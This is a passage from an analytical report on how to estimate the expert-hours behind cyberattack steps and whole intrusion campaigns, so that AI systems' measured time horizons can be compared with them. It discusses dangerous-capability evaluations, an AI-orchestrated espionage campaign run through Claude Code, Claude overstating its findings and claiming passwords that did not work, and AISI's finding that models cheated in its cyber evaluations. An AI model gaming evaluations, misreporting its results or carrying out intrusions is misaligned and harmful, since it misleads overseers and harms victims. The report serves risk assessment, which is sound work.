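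The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). This is a close fit, but it still allows large errors because METR's tasks range from about a second to 16 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error for a single task would be a factor of about 4 in either direction, which is no better than METR's own manual estimates.

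An inferred time isn't enough to predict a model's chance of success either, because discrimination also varies. Suppose a task is one unit harder than a model's ability, and so takes people 2.26 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The model would succeed 2% of the time with the discrimination that Liu and colleagues report for METR's tasks (3.92), and 25% of the time with the value for the occupational tasks (1.10).

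### The check against Cybench

Cybench matters most here because it is the only benchmark in the study that resembles a harmful domain and has recorded human times. Liu and colleagues report that 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the first-solve time.

They left out every challenge that no model solved. With at most 40 challenges, only 12 out of 13, 24 out of 26 and 36 out of 39 round to 92.3%, so the check covers 13, 26 or 39 challenges, of which one, two or three fell outside the band. Thirty-nine seems unlikely, because it would mean that the models failed on only one challenge, although the set is hard and they had one round of at most 15 steps for each attempt. Stanford CRFM, the university centre that built the benchmark, reports on its page *Cybench* (2024) that the hardest challenge took human teams 24 hours and 54 minutes, and that the best models of 2024 solved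 none that had taken teams longer than 11 minutes.

Liu and colleagues also report an R² of 0.45 for Cybench, which is hard to reconcile with such accurate estimates. If this R² refers to the logarithm of time, as the first one does, and the challenges were spread over Cybench's full range of 2 minutes to 25 hours, estimates that nearly all lie within a factor of 2 should produce a value above 0.8. The lower value suggests that the remaining challenges were of fairly similar length, or that the few misses were very large. Either would make the 92.3% less impressive and give little reason to trust the method on day-long challenges.

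The link between Cybench and METR's human times is also weak. In the paper's list of models, nine have Cybench results, and only one of these, GPT-4o, also has METR results. The other eight are linked to METR's tasks indirectly, through models that attempted some third benchmark.

BRIDGE's estimates match the first-solve times, but correct estimates in METR's hours should be longer, because METR's baseliners would usually need more time than the fastest competitors. The most likely explanation is that AI models are relatively good at these puzzles. Their success makes the puzzles look easy, so BRIDGE's estimates are shorter than the times METR's baseliners would need.

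### Judging AI by times inferred from AI

This reasoning is circular. Human time is supposed to be an independent measure of AI systems, but here the AI systems' own successes determine the human time estimates.

Suppose one step of a harmful pathway takes experts 40 hours, but AI models succeed at it as often as they do at METR's one-hour tasks. BRIDGE would estimate the step at one hour. An analyst would compare this with a model's two-hour horizon and conclude that the model can probably do it. That is correct, but the analyst already knew it from watching models succeed. The analyst would also underestimate, by a factor of 40, how much expert labour the model saves an attacker, which is often the more important question.

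Forecasts don't need the conversion to hours either. Predicting when models will manage a step requires only its difficulty b and how fast θ is rising. Converting both into hours makes the forecast easier to understand but not more accurate.

Part of the argument for BRIDGE has the same problem. Liu and colleagues expect difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time because models' abilities grow steadily and because METR found that horizons grow exponentially. They then find that horizons double about every six months and present this as an independent confirmation of METR's trend. It is partly independent because most of the model results are new, but all the human times come from METR's tasks. If METR's times were all double the true values, BRIDGE's horizons would be too, but the doubling time would not change. If only the longest times were too long, progress would look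 faster than it is.

A small set of human times from the same domain would remove the circularity. Researchers could time people on the permissible tasks in that domain, fit a line relating difficulty to hours, and use the line to estimate times only for tasks that nobody may attempt. The Cybench check is an early version of this, but it has too few challenges and uses the wrong kind of human time.

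Hazardous tasks raise two further problems, one of which is refusal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may refuse requests for security reasons, and if a refusal counts as a failure, the task looks harder than it is. Overestimating difficulty by two units would multiply the inferred human time by 5.1. An attacker with a model that doesn't refuse would then find the task much easier than estimated.

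Tasks that no model has solved pose another problem. If every model fails, raising the difficulty estimate b always makes the failures more probable, so the data put a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper limit. Liu and colleagues excluded such challenges for this reason. In a harmful pathway, the steps that no model can yet complete are what keep it out of reach, and the time they take has to be estimated from a stand-in task, a past case or an expert's judgment.

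## Exploit development and other single attack steps

Hundreds of hacking competitions take place every year, and they give researchers harmless stand-in tasks with a record of how long people took, which researchers lack in most other dangerous fields. Four studies have used such tasks to estimate time horizons for single attack steps, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. Three report 50% horizons, which range from 6 minutes to 10.5 hours. Models improved a great deal between the earliest study and the latest, but that can't explain the whole range, because the two studies from 2025 differ by a factor of ten and the lower figure comes from the newer models.

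### Six minutes or an hour

The higher 2025 figure comes from Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day live contest held that March. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe the AI track that their organisation, Palisade Research, ran there. More than 8,000 human teams registered, averaging just over two players each, and about half of them solved at least one challenge. The best of the four AI agents solved 20 of the 62 challenges and finished 859th. The contest platform, Hack The Box, rates a challenge by the median participant's time from first opening it to submitting the answer. By this measure, Petrov and Volkov put the 50% horizon at about one hour.

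Peters, a software engineer, did his study as a hobby project, using five benchmarks that total 552 tasks. The shortest are fragments of terminal commands that take an expert a second, and the longest is a contest challenge that took the fastest team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes, and horizons doubled roughly every five months.

Only the 40 Cybench challenges, 7% of the total, came with recorded human times, all first-solve times. Peters estimated the rest, mostly with AI assistance, which he relied on more as the tasks grew longer and more complex. He had hoped to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most pages were missing or inaccessible, and the creators of the contest benchmarks did not reply.

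### How much the clock can explain

Peters has conceded that first-solve times may have shortened his horizons. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that equally skilled people start a challenge together and that their times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural-log units. The fastest person then typically takes e^(−0.78m) times the median time, where m is the number of standard deviations by which the fastest person usually beats the average.

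With 10 people, m is about 1.5, and the winner takes 30% of the median time. With 100 people, m is about 2.5, and the winner takes 14%. With about 400, the winner would take a tenth of the median time, and that tenfold difference equals the entire gap between the two studies. Real contests probably have a wider spread because entrants range from casual players to professionals, which would increase the winner's lead.

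If teammates share a challenge, one recorded hour can represent several expert-hours. But the recorded time can also be too long, if the clock started with the contest and the team finished other challenges first. Correcting the contest times would probably not lengthen Peters's horizon by the full factor, because 362 of his 552 tasks are short terminal commands whose times don't depend on any contest.

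Palisade's time estimates have a different problem, which is that they include time people spend eating, sleeping or working on other challenges. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, professionals had up to 10 hours of active work during four days of access to a live network, so the same effort could count as 10 hours or as 96.

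*AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges in attacking AI systems, reports even stranger human times. One challenge took people 41.6 hours on average, although 82% of them solved it and AI models needed about a minute. The longest average is 2,440 hours, more than a year of full-time work. These are almost certainly elapsed times, including long periods when nobody was working on the challenge. An analyst who treated them as expert-hours would greatly overestimate the models' time horizons.

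It is also unclear which group of people Palisade's one-hour figure describes. Petrov and Volkov write of a median participant, but the caption of their chart refers to the top 1% of human teams. They recalculated the horizon with different shares of the leaderboard counted as experts, and it stayed at a similar order of magnitude. First-solve times are a stricter standard than any of these groups' times, because they take the fastest solve on each challenge, whichever team achieved it. Only people who submit a correct answer have a recorded time, so on a hard challenge the median solver may be far better than the median entrant.

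A professional working alone would probably be slower than the fastest team but need fewer hours than Palisade recorded. Using that person's time as the measure would bring the two horizons closer together. They might still differ, because the AI agents differed too. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, or 15 on the easier contest challenges. Palisade invited outside teams to compete, and the developers of the best agent had spent about 500 hours designing it. Palisade's own three agents solved only two to five of the same 62 challenges. Petrov and Volkov attribute this to software that could not interact properly with external machines.

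They also report that GPT-4o's success rate on InterCode-CTF, one of the benchmarks Peters used, rose from 40% to 92% after they and two colleagues spent five weeks improving the agent. Familiarity with the tasks would instead have raised models' scores in Peters's study, since he thinks they had almost certainly seen many of his tasks in training, whereas the Cyber Apocalypse challenges came from a live event.

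The difference between the two measures of human time is large enough to explain the whole gap, and probably explains a good part of it. Separating its effect from that of agent design would require scoring the same agents on the same challenges against both measures.

### Asking and timing professionals

In a later note, Peters acknowledged that all his data on longer tasks came from competitions, which cover a small part of real offensive work. He and Jack Payne planned an extension with several runs per task and time estimates from a paid security expert. They would check the estimates against first-solve times where those existed, and add two benchmarks built on real software vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

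Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a study in 2026 that used the same combination of seven benchmarks, according to 4o4 AI's summary of an account in the newsletter *Import AI*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study drew on 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

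It is less certain how many of those tasks a professional completed while being timed. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, invited professionals to contribute "real-world time data" on tasks matched to their skills. 4o4 AI describes the resulting figures as time estimates that the ten professionals calibrated, which is weaker than timing every task. Each expert would have had to do 29 tasks for every task to be attempted once, and make 116 attempts to match METR's average of about four per task. Many of the human times are therefore probably estimates.

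Lyptus's horizons are much longer than Peters's results would have predicted. His 6-minute horizon, doubling every five months, would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when the two models came out, but Lyptus's figure is ten times that. The growth rates are similar, with Lyptus's horizons doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Part of the jump may be real, since both models were above Lyptus's own trend. The rest must come from the new tasks, the new human times and better agents. These changed the level of the horizons far more than their rate of growth, and any comparison with a pathway of a given length depends on the level.

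The token budget also has a large effect on the measured horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from two million to ten million tokens, which is equivalent to ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate of growth. The human times were the same in both cases, so a horizon in expert-hours means little without the token budget used to measure it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of "narrow" cyber tasks. Each requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained setting. AISI grades their difficulty by the skill they require, from that of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of a specialist. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours.

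AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The equivalent 50% horizon depends on how steeply success falls with task length. It would be 64 minutes if the steepness were 1, and a little over two hours if it were 0.66, the value calculated earlier from OpenAI's data. The system AISI measured at 16 minutes may therefore be more capable than the one Palisade measured at an hour.

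In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded that trend, but the suite is too easy to measure by how much. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

The horizon is estimated from where success starts to fall on the fitted curve. If a model almost never fails, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results nearly as well as one of 200, so the results set a lower limit on the horizon but no useful upper one. Tasks that no model can solve have the opposite problem. AISI keeps its token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate horizons. An attacker has no reason to observe this limit, and AISI itself allows up to 100 million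 tokens in its tests on simulated networks.

AISI also has only a few human baselines for the six longest tasks. If the experts it timed were unusually slow, it has overestimated both the length of these tasks and the time horizons of the models that complete them.

| Study | Tasks | Source of the human times | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, 2025 | 62 contest challenges | Participants' elapsed time, described both as the median participant's and as that of the top 1% of teams | About 1 hour at 50% |
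| Peters, 2025 | 552 tasks, from 1 second to 25 hours | Fastest team for 40 tasks, estimates for the rest | About 6 minutes at 50% |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 tasks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | About 3 hours at 50%, or 10.5 hours for one model with more tokens |
| AISI, 2026 | Narrow suite, up to 12 hours | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5; newest models near or beyond the suite's limit |

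### Writing an exploit for real software

Contest organisers want someone to solve their challenge before the event ends, but real software may not be exploitable in so short a time. The best evidence on how long exploits take to develop is RAND's study of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group that RAND calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a nation-state. More than 70% took a month or less to develop. Threatpost, a security news site, reports that RAND found a median of 22 days and a maximum of 2.5 years.

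The median of 22 days is much longer than the 12 hours of AISI's longest task, but it presumably measures calendar time rather than expert-hours, because BUSBY's records include the dates of each vulnerability's discovery and exploit. Over 22 days, one person would work about 126 hours full-time or 31 hours at quarter-time, and two people working full-time would put in 251 hours.

For a model with a 10.5-hour horizon and a steepness of 1, these three readings give success probabilities of 8%, 25% and 4%. The calculation also assumes that a horizon measured largely on contest puzzles applies to commercial software, which nobody has established.

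If development times were log-normal, with half under 22 days and 71% under 30, the slowest of the 207 exploits should have taken about 100 days. It actually took roughly nine times as long, about 2.5 years. It seems more likely that the project sat idle for most of that time than that someone worked on it full-time for about 5,000 hours, but we can't be sure without a log of the hours worked.

Defences have changed since many of these exploits were written. RAND found that protections introduced around 2007 shifted which type of memory flaw BUSBY exploited. It found no statistically significant differences in development time between kinds of vulnerability, probably because it had too few cases, so analysts can't use the data to set different times for easy and difficult classes of flaw. Work can also continue after an exploit first succeeds. Threatpost quotes RAND's list of further costs,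 which includes setting up test infrastructure and adapting the exploit to several versions of a product.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched about 11,000 public exploits with records of the flaws they use. On average, the exploits were published 37 days after the software's maker released a patch. This is close to RAND's range, but it measures the delay between patch and publication, not the time spent writing the exploit. Someone may have written an exploit in a day and published it weeks later. Some exploits were finished before the patch existed, including the 14% that were published before it. Once an exploit is public, a later attacker can skip most of the work, so the expert time for this step may fall from weeks to the time needed to adapt someone else's code.

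Reports on newer AI systems describe success on real vulnerabilities but don't state how much expert time it saves. Peters's later note cites OpenAI's result that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% of CVE-Bench on the first attempt, compared with 40% for GPT-5 a few months earlier. AISI mentions that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, but gives no figure in hours.

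RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) describes contest challenges that had defeated both novices and fairly technical people who used 2025 chatbots. RAND now considers challenges of this kind accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Hours saved" is the wrong measure for someone who could not have done the task in any amount of time.

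### Finding the flaw in the first place

RAND's 22 days for writing an exploit start after someone has found the vulnerability. The time needed to find it is much harder to state, because someone searching a program may find a usable flaw in the first hour or never.

Most test tasks remove this uncertainty, because contestants know that a solution exists. CyberGym uses real software, but its Level 1 version also gives the agent a description of a vulnerability that has already been reported and patched, as the security company depthfirst explains in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The agent has to locate the known vulnerability in the code and prove that it exists. That skill is useful for attacking systems whose owners are slow to install patches, but the hours it takes are weak evidence of how long it would take to discover a new vulnerability.

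RAND's data on how long vulnerabilities stay secret give some indirect evidence about discovery. BUSBY's vulnerabilities stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people independently found and disclosed 5.7% of those that were still secret.

RAND offers two explanations for the low rate of rediscovery, with opposite implications for how long an attacker needs. Vulnerabilities may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case finding some flaw could be quick. Or they may be so hard to find that few people succeed, in which case any search is likely to be long. The rediscovery rate alone can't show which is right. The experts whom Sommestad and colleagues surveyed were closer to the first explanation, since they thought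 two weeks of testing would give an even chance of finding a severe flaw, but that was an opinion about a hypothetical product.

Search time also depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who can use any flaw in any of a hundred products has a much easier search than someone who needs a particular kind of flaw in one well-tested product. An estimate therefore needs a stated target as well as a chance of success.

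Long searches may also be easier for AI systems than their length suggests. If a search splits into independent pieces, such as separate parts of a program or separate products, many copies of a model can examine them at once. The relevant task length is then the length of one piece, just as METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. Writing the exploit is harder to divide because its parts depend on one another. Peters notes that a single wrong step can ruin an exploit chain, with little feedback about what went wrong. A hundred hours of exploit writing may therefore require a much longer horizon than a hundred hours of searching.

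## Whole intrusion campaigns

Writing an exploit is one part of an intrusion. Attackers also choose a target, acquire servers to work from, move from the first machine to others and find what they came for. A spying operation may then stay in the network for months. Attackers have little reason to publish the hours they spend. The available figures come from guesses about famous cases, investigators' timelines, leaked office records and simulated attacks, and range from 20 to 64,000 hours.

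### The SolarWinds estimate

The figure of 64,000 hours dates from 2023, when a research fellow working on AI risk asked what kind of AI system could match a state hacking group. The main case was the SolarWinds hack, which investigators attribute to the Russian state. The attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a product of the software company SolarWinds, and every customer who installed the update let them in. The fellow estimated the labour by multiplying three numbers:

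200 people × 40 hours a week × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

The head-count is based on a claim by technology executives, who told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. The attackers had breached the executives' own companies, and the executives therefore had a reason to make the operation sound formidable, so the fellow cut the number to 200. No evidence supported 200 in particular, and the fellow defended it only by saying that order-of-magnitude accuracy was enough.

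The eight weeks are a guess too. The operation lasted 14 months, from the first test code in October 2019 to its discovery in December 2020, and the fellow assumed that each person worked on it full-time for about two of them. The total changes in proportion to each guess:

| People | Full-time weeks each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 6,400 |
| 200 | 8 | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 320,000 |
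| 200 | 61 (all 14 months) | 488,000 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 2,440,000 |

The first row is for a hypothetical small team, and the last assumes that the executives were right and that nobody ever worked on anything else. The true figure is probably between the two, which differ by a factor of almost 400.

The fellow also proposed 10,000 hours as a lower bound for attacks on high-value targets, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. The fellow based this estimate on APT1, a Chinese hacking group that controlled its attacks through about 1,000 servers around the world, with the intuition that acquiring so many would take at least 10,000 hours of skilled work. But this doesn't establish a lower bound, because attackers can rent servers or infect machines automatically, and the thousandth server then takes far less labour than the first.

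Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, is better evidence for a large total. The fellow cites an estimate that ten highly skilled engineers would have needed two to three years to write it. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 40,000 to 60,000 hours for the software alone. This is also an estimate, but it is for a specific piece of work.

A reader objected that 10,000 hours might be high because hackers vary so much in ability, and the fellow largely agreed. The fellow replied that an outstanding team might need only hundreds or thousands of hours, though hundreds seemed implausible, and that a weak team might need hundreds of thousands. If a few thousand hours can be enough, 10,000 is at best a typical value, not a lower bound.

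Even an exact total would not be a task length in METR's sense. On the fellow's assumptions, 200 people each spent 320 hours on the operation, and they could work at the same time because the work divided into parts. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 1 would have a 0.02% chance of completing a single 64,000-hour task and a 3.6% chance of completing a 320-hour one. The longest part that one person had to complete alone probably took less than 320 hours.

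The attackers also had more than one victim. The fellow lists six US government bodies that lost emails or suffered a breach, an average of about 10,700 hours each, and counting companies would lower that figure. But an attacker who wanted only one of the six would have saved little time, because most of the preparation served all of them.

### What incident responders' clocks record

Companies that investigate break-ins publish durations every year. One common measure is dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry into a network and the intruder's detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the global median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, in cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Another common measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first foothold on one machine and the first move to another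 in the same network.

Both measure calendar time, and the amount of work done in that time is unknown. Fourteen days could contain 80 hours of work by one person working full time, 800 hours by ten people, or one hour of work followed by nearly two weeks of inactivity.

Dwell time ends when the victim notices the intrusion, which has little to do with how much work the attackers did. Better monitoring shortens it, and so does a ransom demand, which reveals the attackers. Spies want to stay hidden, so a long dwell time may mean that they are succeeding. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and presumably spend much of that time doing those jobs.

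Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of these long cases it handled in 2025. The median can therefore change even if each type of intrusion takes as long as before.

Both measures leave out preparation because it happens before they begin. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) uses dwell time as a rough proxy for how long attackers pursue a goal, but warns that forensic work usually begins at the point of entry because earlier reconnaissance and tool-building leave few traces. In the SolarWinds case, customers installed the infected update in spring 2020, about five months after the attackers started testing code, so a customer's dwell time would leave out that earlier work.

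The median is also a poor guide to any one intrusion. In Zhang's breakdown of Mandiant's cases, about 42% of intruders were detected within a week, while about 12% stayed for more than six months.

A measured interval can shrink sharply even when nobody does less work. In many criminal intrusions, one group breaks in and passes the access to a second group, which steals data or installs ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in and the second group does its preparation beforehand. Breakout time can shrink in the same way if attackers script their first move in advance.

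M-Trends also reports a mean "time to exploit" of minus seven days. The figure is negative because the count starts when the software's maker releases a patch, and attackers often exploit the flaw before then. Dwell time and breakout time are easier to mistake for labour than a negative number is, because they look like plausible amounts of work. The only labour Mandiant counts is its own, which came to over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

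### Payrolls and timesheets

Leaks from hacking groups give more direct evidence of labour time. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, one of the most active ransomware groups. According to Krebs on Security (2022), most Conti staff earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and many complained of working for days without sleep or breaks.

Analysts disagree on how many people that was. Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns* cites an analysis by the security company Secureworks, which found almost 500 people in the chats, 81 of them on the payroll at an average salary of $1,800 a month. Another security company, Varonis, identified five teams in a salary discussion from the leak, and the four largest numbers it lists (62, 23, 6 and 6) already add up to 97. The counts may refer to different months, or some of the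 500 may have been outsiders.

At 160 hours a month each, 81 people work about 13,000 hours a month and 500 people work 80,000. Dividing these totals by the number of victims per month gives the hours per intrusion. If Conti attacked a hypothetical 20 victims a month, each intrusion would take about 650 hours with 81 staff and 4,000 with 500. The complaints about overwork suggest that 160 hours is too low for at least some of the staff.

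These averages can overstate or understate the time an intrusion takes. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* describes testers, who checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and "crypters", who disguised it. Their work served many intrusions, so attacking one more victim would have taken fewer hours than the average. But some of the labour behind each intrusion may not appear on the payroll. CIS's *The Conti Leaks* explains that a ransomware group can buy access to a network from a broker instead of breaking in itself. The broker's hours are part of the harmful pathway, and an AI system without money would have to do that work itself.

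A newer leak, from October 2025, includes actual hours. It contains internal documents of APT35, an Iranian state hacking group also known as Charming Kitten. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes monthly reviews that list each operator's hours worked, tasks completed and success at phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). The security company CloudSEK found timesheets in which one operator recorded more than 202 hours a month, or about 47 a week.

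The reviews list both hours and tasks, so an analyst could in principle estimate the hours per task. That estimate would need careful handling, because an operator's month may include several campaigns and ordinary office duties, and a timesheet can record attendance instead of work. DomainTools also describes the unit as quota-driven, which gives its operators a reason to exaggerate what they did. Still, these are labour hours from people who carried out real intrusions, which the SolarWinds estimate lacked.

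Criminal indictments of hackers are usually less informative. They name defendants and give dates, which provide a minimum headcount and a span of calendar time, but prosecutors do not have to prove how many hours anyone worked.

### The human share of an AI-run campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports how many minutes people spent on particular steps of a real operation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort, mostly by choosing targets and approving major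 steps.

In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest times went with Claude's shortest times, and the longest with the longest, the operator contributed 3% to 5% of the combined time in these examples.

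That is well below 10–20%. People may have done more in other phases, or "effort" may mean something other than time. Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, which are poor evidence of what the operators did when they weren't using Claude.

If all 30 targets had gone through both steps, the operators would have spent 7 to 30 minutes on each, or 3.5 to 15 hours in total. The approvals presumably took less time than that, because most targets never got that far. But they were only part of the campaign's human labour. The group first had to build the software that directed Claude, and the developers of the best agent in Petrov and Volkov's hacking contest spent about 500 hours on theirs. Operators also had to check Claude's results, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic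 suspects that other teams took over the access afterwards, but it can see only what the attackers did with Claude.

Claude's hours can't be counted as expert-hours either, because at its peak the operation made several requests per second, faster than any person could. Four hours of Claude's work might replace weeks of expert work, or it might consist largely of scanning that a human attacker would also automate. To convert Claude's hours into expert-hours, someone would have to estimate how long an expert would need for the same steps.

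The labour of a successful intrusion should include the unsuccessful attempts that came with it. If "a handful" means four or five, the group attacked six to eight organisations for each success. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS, notes that the operation's actual impact is unknown. GTG-1002 was unusual for its time, since Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches directly resulted from AI.

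### A network attack of 20 hours

AISI avoids the problem of missing records by building networks for AI systems to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections and one human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. That is an average of about 38 minutes per step.

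AISI presents the 20 hours as an estimate, but it is possible to time people on such attacks. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings from three large experiments in which people attacked simulated networks. IARPA (2025), the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes the third, in which 20 skilled attackers each spent two eight-hour days on a simulated company network, a total of 320 hours of recorded expert labour. The researchers wanted to study how attackers make decisions, but they could also use the recordings to time each step. They could not use them to time a full 20-hour attack, because everyone had to stop after 16 hours.

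The SolarWinds figure is 3,200 times as large as AISI's, but both could be right because they cover different work. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to the network, so the expert-hours exclude choosing the target, acquiring servers and getting in. The SolarWinds fellow thought these steps made up most of a state group's workload. The network also contains weaknesses that AISI put there, and nobody defends it. An estimate for a real attack on a similar network would have to add the missing steps to the 20 hours.

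Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10, while GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement from three successes to six could be luck, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 11% to 60% for three and 31% to 83% for six). The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, after the earlier version had failed every time. Later models have improved further, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come close to completing "The Last Ones".

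AISI does not calculate time horizons from these networks because it has only two of them, but "The Last Ones" allows a rough test of whether horizons measured on other tasks predict success at an intrusion. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With a steepness of 1, the model should succeed at a 20-hour task like this one 37.5% of the time. It failed all ten attempts, completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps. At that success rate, ten failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time.

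The bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, fits the results better. It gives a 21% chance of success per attempt, so ten failures in a row would happen about 10% of the time. Other explanations are that METR's baseliners would need more than 20 hours for this attack, or that a long chain of connected steps is harder for a model than a software task of the same length. Results from one network aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but for this model, converting hours to danger would have made the attack look more feasible than it was.

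If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt by Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so ten would cost about $850, though a stronger model may cost more. On a real network, each failed attempt might also alert the victim.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the end of a simulated attack through a flaw in the test, its success is weak evidence that it can do work that takes an expert 20 hours, so someone has to read the record of the run before counting it.

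### People who never finish

Asking how long an intrusion takes assumes that the person attempting it will eventually succeed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each simulating an operation from start to finish. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly all failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI.

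Participants had eight hours, so for almost everyone the trial shows only that the harder chains would take more than eight hours. A few successes in such a trial aren't enough to estimate reliably how long everyone else would need. Suppose 50 people try for eight hours and one finishes near the end. Under the exponential model described earlier, which assumes a constant chance of finishing in any hour, the estimated median time would be about 277 hours. If a second person also finished near the end, perhaps by luck, the estimate would halve to about 139 hours.

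Even 277 hours may be too low an estimate for someone who lacks the necessary knowledge. That person may keep trying the same few ideas and get nowhere, however long they work. If more than half of a group would never finish, the group has no median completion time.

Failure is also common among more experienced people. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 professional-grade challenges. Of the human-only teams, 46% completed at least one challenge, compared with 73% of teams that used AI agents. More than half of the human-only teams therefore have no completion time for any challenge.

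Missing times also distort comparisons of speed. Among people who completed a challenge in the RAND trial, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and the corresponding figure for technical participants was 1.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the share who finished was also 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, though the trial's estimates of such gains were generally not significant either.

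If the extra finishers were weaker novices who would have failed without AI, they were probably slower than the rest. Their times would raise the AI group's average, so the comparison would understate how much AI helped. Refusals also slowed the AI group down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests.

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required almost no security knowledge and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

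AI did the task in under an hour, but the people who failed after eight hours were not experts in breaking into networks, so the trial doesn't show how long an expert would need. A specialist might have needed two hours or twelve. The trial does show who could not do the task in a day, which matters a great deal for judging the danger from novices.

One result of the follow-up makes any intrusion harder to measure. A model attacking a system found the progress that a different model had left there and used it to save time and money. A real attacker may likewise find a network that someone else has already broken into. Kutscher reports that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 got in through an earlier compromise, twice the share of the year before. In those operations, someone else had already spent the hours needed for the first break-in.

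## Laboratory work

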